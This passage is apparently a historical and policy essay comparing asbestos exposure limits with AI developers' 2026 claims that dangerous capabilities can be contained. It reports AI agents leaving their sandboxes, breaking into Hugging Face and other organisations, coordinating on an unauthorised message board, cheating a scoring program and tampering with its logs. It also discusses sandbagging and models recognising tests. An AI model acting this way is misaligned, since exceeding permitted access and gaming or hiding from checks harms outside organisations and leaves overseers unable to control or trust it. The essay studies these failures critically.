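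Barlow, Sahmel and colleagues (2017), in *History of knowledge and evolution of occupational health and regulatory aspects*, make a similar argument about American industrial hygienists. They write that scientists began to characterise asbestos as a carcinogen only in the mid-1950s. This is roughly right if "characterise" means measuring the risk, but by then several doctors had suspected or asserted a link to cancer for almost twenty years. They have better support for their claim that improved instruments in the late 1960s made it possible to relate disease to dust more precisely.

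The American government's conduct may be the strongest evidence that people were following the standards of their time. Schachtman Law points out that the government relied on 5 mppcf as a protective limit into the 1960s, both as an employer and as a buyer of asbestos products. It often failed to meet that limit in its own shipyards. Officials are unlikely to have relied on the limit because they wanted to deceive workers for a manufacturer's profit. But the government needed ships, so it was not a neutral judge of how much dust was tolerable. Egilman and Reinert add that the limit drew severe criticism between 1946 and 1968, so officials had reasons to doubt it.

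Litigation has shaped the work of both groups. Castleman and Egilman testified for people who sued asbestos companies, and McCulloch consulted for plaintiffs' lawyers. Paustenbach, one of Barlow's co-authors, has testified for companies, and Schachtman is a defence lawyer. What people knew about asbestos in the past has itself become a subject of expert testimony. In a report from The Crescent Group, one consultant describes qualifying in West Virginia in 2002 to testify on "historical awareness" of the hazards of asbestos.

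These interests affect the questions people ask as well as the answers. Lawyers ask what a particular company knew and when, and they have paid much less attention to why inspectors, unions and insurers did not do more. The two camps agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Schachtman Law's *History of Silica Litigation* accepts that important scientists linked asbestosis to lung cancer well before there was a consensus. The camps still dispute whether a company had to act on those warnings or could wait until most experts agreed.

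### Four explanations

There are at least four explanations for why dust limits failed to protect workers for so long. The table gives the kind of evidence that would favour each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| People did not know about the danger | They improved conditions soon after they learned of it |
| Studies ended too soon | The same workers had much more disease when researchers followed them for longer |
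| Companies withheld results | Unpublished findings were alarming, and officials acted when similar findings became public |
| People accepted some deaths | They expected a certain amount of harm and kept the limit anyway |

Ignorance is a good explanation for the neglect of mesothelioma before 1960. Wedler reported in 1943 that asbestos workers were prone to it, but few doctors anywhere had seen enough cases to recognise a pattern. Ignorance is a much weaker explanation for the neglect of lung cancer. If it had been the main obstacle, German factories should have become much safer soon after the government recognised the disease, but dust readings from the early 1950s show that many were still extremely dusty.

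The results at Rochdale and among the American insulators became worse with longer observation, which is strong evidence that studies ended too soon. Honest researchers could make this mistake, but it was less excusable for asbestosis, because Merewether's 1930 report had already shown how strongly the disease depended on length of service.

It is harder to say how much difference the withheld results made. Germany is a rough comparison. Nordmann and Sorge published their mouse tumours in 1941, and compensation followed two years later. But Nordmann wrote that Baader was already convinced of the danger, so the experiment may have had little influence. Americans could read about it in 1949, and ACGIH did not change its limit. This suggests that publishing the early Saranac results would not have been enough by itself to change the limit, although American hygienists might have trusted an American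 laboratory more than a German one.

Before the late 1960s, few people said openly that they accepted deaths from asbestos. Drinker came close when he defended wartime practices that he would not have tolerated in peacetime. Others may have made the same judgement without saying so when they asked for more proof before lowering a limit. Waiting for more cancer cases means that more workers breathe the dust, whether or not anyone has decided that this is acceptable.

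ACGIH's committee demanded stronger evidence of danger than of safety. It adopted 5 mppcf based on the thin 1938 survey, yet its leading toxicologist found Doll's lung cancers too few to justify changing the limit. This double standard is hard to explain by ignorance alone, but it does not prove that the committee knowingly accepted deaths, because inertia could also have produced it.

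## Claims that dangerous AI capabilities can be contained

The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They accept that some models could help people make weapons or break into computer networks, but say they can keep those abilities from causing harm. They isolate models during tests, limit who can use them, monitor what they do and train them to refuse dangerous requests. This resembles controlled use, because the product stays on sale while its maker promises to manage the hazard. In 2026, however, models from four companies got into other organisations' computers during tests.

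### How a developer builds the claim

To claim that a dangerous AI capability can be contained, a developer names the capability, sets a threshold for it, tests each model against the threshold, adds safeguards to models that reach it, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, applies these steps to three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, also by OpenAI, defines High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to open up new ones. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced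 AI capabilities*. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI's management decides.

An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI had to do so sixteen months later, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, and two days later began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

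OpenAI released a model that had crossed its highest capability threshold. The law prohibits employers from exceeding a dust limit, but a capability threshold only determines which safeguards the developer must add, so the public's protection depends on whether those safeguards work.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly committed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, but now considers some commitments sensible only if competitors match them.

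In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any company is, with or without a policy. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic publishes safety recommendations for the whole industry, a list of its own goals, and regular Risk Reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the change as replacing hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic.

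Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes such arguments about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its eight claims on the subject include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. It then rates the remaining risk in words. In August Anthropic raised this rating from "very low" to "low", partly because of what models had done in recent cybersecurity tests. Webull reports that Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still have supported "very low".

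### The breaches of 2026

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into its systems. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had been testing how well they could find and exploit software flaws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents had left their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to confine them, and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

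IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI was not the first to find the break-in. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

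OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents attacked the company because they expected to find the test's answers there. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked.

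The damage was small. Hugging Face reported that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with such tests. But according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI traced the behaviour to more than two months before the breach and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of agents breaking out of their test environments.

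Other developers then checked their own records. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed in September. On 5 August Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company after a testing firm's mistake gave the model internet access. The table compares four cases for which both dates are known.

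| Developer and target | When it happened | How it came to light | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face detected the intruder | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Anthropic reviewed old test runs | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | Google disclosed it after the *Wall Street Journal* enquired | 18 September |
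| OpenAI, an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring detected it | By 25 September |

(The April date comes from the Anadolu Agency's July report on Anthropic's disclosure, and the last date from the Press Trust of India.)

The developers paused some of their work. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A month later an agent escaped again, from a training run. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India, and it shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment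 and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many such incidents there have been. California's complaint, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but had made only 27 public. No court has tested these claims, and not every loss of control was necessarily a successful attack. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these were presumably trivial.

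Anthropic's latest pause came on 30 November, when it postponed training its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, calls it a pause in the general release of new advanced models, whereas the other accounts describe a delay in training.

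### What outside evaluators could check

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that the three people who investigated the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The version that Redwood Research published gives an earlier starting date, 26 June. Either way, the investigation did not cover May, when the behaviour first appeared.

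OpenAI could remove material from the investigators' report. The investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. A commenter on the version posted on the forum LessWrong still objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. He wanted the investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

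METR has also proposed that outsiders trace misbehaviour back to the training that produced it, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In November OpenAI began a pilot programme that gives METR and three other groups access to its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that one of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

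METR had more time at Anthropic, where it spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up AI development. A company whose models improve too quickly may lose the ability to understand and control them, so Anthropic's policy requires it to say when it makes, or expects to make, two years of normal progress in one year. The requirement applies only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the acceleration.

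In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw a private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that test scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes 2, the scores cannot show whether Anthropic was above or below it, even if they are a fair measure of progress.

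Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its IPO prospectus. It based the decision on the models it expected to build rather than those it had. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

Basing the decision on expected models was cautious, because test scores show a speed-up only after it has happened, but it also made the decision harder to check. METR reported that Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing some forecasts for future models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the heavy redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them, saying the details were commercially sensitive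 and might show other developers how to go faster.

### Where the comparison with asbestos holds

In 2019 the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain likened machine learning to asbestos in the health news outlet STAT, because it was spreading everywhere before anyone knew its harmful effects and would be hard to remove. The writer Cory Doctorow has since made the same comparison for AI that companies install in haste and later generations will have to dig out. Neither was asking whether a developer can contain a dangerous capability, so their comparisons don't support the one between containment and dust limits.

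The British hygienists who proposed a limit of 2 f/ml in 1968 calculated the risk of asbestosis but not of cancer. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar gap. It sets thresholds for three categories of capability and lists other dangers for which OpenAI was still developing tests, including undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming in tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of their skill at cyberattacks, for which OpenAI had a threshold. The breach also depended on their readiness to cheat, cooperate and leave the sandbox without being asked, which a skill score does not measure.

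The parallel is partial, because Anthropic assesses misalignment separately and OpenAI openly listed what it could not yet measure. But asbestos workers gained little protection from similar openness when ACGIH briefly acknowledged that its limit was meant to prevent asbestosis.

AI tests can also be too narrow to detect the abilities they are meant to measure. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. A tester who leaves these out may underestimate the model, much as a doctor who X-rays new recruits will underestimate asbestosis. By August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models had instead reached the top of its best task-based tests of AI research, so the tests could no longer measure how much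 further the models' abilities went.

Rare behaviour is harder still to test for. Suppose each of the three break-ins Anthropic announced in July happened in a separate run, which makes the rate three in 141,000, or one in 47,000. A tester who looked at 1,000 runs would have about a one in fifty chance of seeing a break-in, yet a million runs would include about 21. These figures probably understate the danger, since most of the 141,000 runs presumably gave the model no way to reach an outside system. The rate could be far higher among runs where the model could reach one, but calculating it requires Anthropic's records.

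AI developers hold nearly all the records of this kind, just as the asbestos companies held their workers' X-rays and death certificates. Outsiders learned of Google's three break-ins about four months later, after a newspaper asked about them. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had published reports of only a third of its losses of control.

The terms for outside scientists are better than they were at Saranac, where the sponsors owned the results and had the findings of tumours in mice cut from the published paper. Anthropic could redact METR's review, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR also published unwelcome conclusions. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk from automated research very low, did not adequately support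 that conclusion.

McCandlish's reason for secrecy also has no counterpart in the asbestos letters. Publishing how to speed up AI research might help others do it, whereas publishing the results on mice would not have made asbestos more dangerous. But outsiders cannot tell from a blacked-out page whether the company is protecting the public or its own business.

Asbestos controls failed most badly outside the factories, among builders who cut the finished sheets. The AI breaches of 2026 happened in the equivalent of the factory, during tests run by developers and their contractors. At OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The breaches therefore tell us less about use by ordinary customers, who get models with more safeguards, but are more worrying as evidence about developers, who were supposed to have the best supervision.

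Safeguards on released models can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in August that a classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content, had had a gap for eleven months. The company could still repair it. Most leading developers run their models on their own servers, so they can monitor use and change the safeguards after release. Manufacturers had no such control over the asbestos roofing sheets they sold. A developer that lets people download a model gives up most of this control, which makes the comparison with asbestos cement much closer.

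Cost influences AI safeguards, as Greenberg found it influenced the British asbestos limits. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because competitors had not made the same promise, and it now commits to matching a competitor's better safeguards if it can do so at similar cost. It also writes its own thresholds. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which it said was to fit the danger better. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to take precautions with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, whereas asbestos companies seldom took precautions against dust below the limit.

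### Where it breaks down

The largest difference in the developers' favour is that they can find out sooner when a safeguard fails. Mesothelioma takes decades to appear, so nobody in 1938 could have learned quickly that the 5 mppcf limit was too high. OpenAI knew within about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the slowest disclosure in the table took about four months. Developers can therefore correct a bad safeguard while the people who designed it are still in their jobs.

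But only failures that leave traces in somebody else's computers are typically discovered quickly. In its Risk Report, Anthropic also considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. If a model did this in safety research, the effect might go unnoticed for a long time. Developers can also learn from small failures only if those happen before a large one.

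Asbestos fibres, unlike models, do not respond to the measures people take against them. A ventilation fan that removes half the dust today will remove about half tomorrow. The agents in July looked for ways round their controls and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Anthropic lists, among the limitations of its Risk Report, that its models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. (Factory managers could clean up before an inspection, but the dust itself could not.)

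The best reason to think that containment could eventually work better than controlled use did is that developers can change a model. No treatment made chrysotile harmless while leaving it useful, but developers can retrain a model that cheats, and may one day be able to examine its internal workings well enough to confirm that the retraining succeeded.

The third difference is that AI has no dose-response curve. OSHA could estimate how many workers would die at its limit, and although the figure was very uncertain, others could criticise its assumptions and recalculate it. Nobody has a unit of dangerous capability comparable to the fibre-year, or a record of harm at different doses. Regulators can draw a straight line from the measured harm at high doses of asbestos to the likely harm at low ones, but nobody has the measurements to do this for AI. When Anthropic calls a risk "low", a reader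 can't tell whether it means a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million.

A single failure to contain AI could also do far more harm than a single failure to control asbestos. Asbestos kills people individually, and setting a limit slightly too high causes slightly more deaths. Accepting a 1% risk for each worker, as BOHS did for early asbestosis, means that about ten workers in 1,000 fall ill. By contrast, a 1% yearly risk of a single disaster that affects everyone adds up to a 26% chance of that disaster over 30 years.

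Whether AI could cause such a disaster is disputed. In his September essay, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast by the head of one company, and the damage at Hugging Face was slight. But one of the METR and Redwood investigators wrote in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last. If these fears are justified, fast feedback is less of an advantage for AI over asbestos, because nobody could use the lessons of the worst failure.

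### The case for going ahead, and the case against

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) gives the fullest recent defence of containment. He argues that the risks from AI depend on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He accepts that developers can never reduce the risks to zero, but thinks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small." He considers it neither feasible nor desirable to stop development altogether, because AI will bring great benefits and authoritarian states might otherwise build it first. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed it could do so safely.

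Some evidence supports the argument. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports that it has built an automated system for finding ways past its safeguards against biological weapons. The company wanted the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses, and says it met this target almost three months early. METR independently agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. Anthropic also delayed its next model by at least six weeks, a substantial sacrifice when the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

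Amodei also asks for regulation, proposing laws that would require risk assessments and independent testing, place evaluators inside the companies, limit how far AI may take over its own development, and let regulators block models whose risks they consider unacceptable. QAMA and Johns-Manville did not ask for anything like this. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that critics thought would override much state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. He also lists a letter in which the company told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as a result of misconfigured tests rather than evidence of misaligned goals. Misconfigured tests explain how a model could reach the internet, but not why it attacked what it found there. Anthropic later retreated from the letter.

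Anthropic also has a great deal of money at stake. It raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record. As with Doll and Turner and Newall, this interest is a reason to check its claims, but it does not make them false.

Opponents want developers to establish safety first. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public strongly supports it and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. The full text appears in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center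 for AI Safety published its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

The statement reverses the burden of proof that ACGIH's committee applied to asbestos. Stokinger wanted more cancer cases before he would lower the limit, while the signatories want agreement on safety before development continues. They do not say who counts as a scientist or what evidence should persuade those scientists. Those details would matter because scientists can agree on a narrow question and leave the dangerous one open. In 1938 most specialists could have agreed that less dust meant less asbestosis without knowing whether 5 mppcf prevented cancer.

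A defender of the developers can object that asbestos is one case, and that people chose it for comparison because it went badly. One failure does not show how often expert assurances fail. To estimate that, someone would have to list assurances made before the outcome was known and count how many held up. ACGIH's list of exposure limits could be a start, since it covered several hundred substances, most of which never became notorious. But that count would be hard to interpret, because many of the substances have had little close study, and a limit can look successful when nobody has checked.

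The objection is correct about frequency, so the asbestos case cannot be used to estimate the probability that AI containment will fail. It is weaker against the comparisons of method. People can check whether AI companies' tests measure the relevant harm, and whether outsiders can see the data, without knowing how many other industries got these things wrong.
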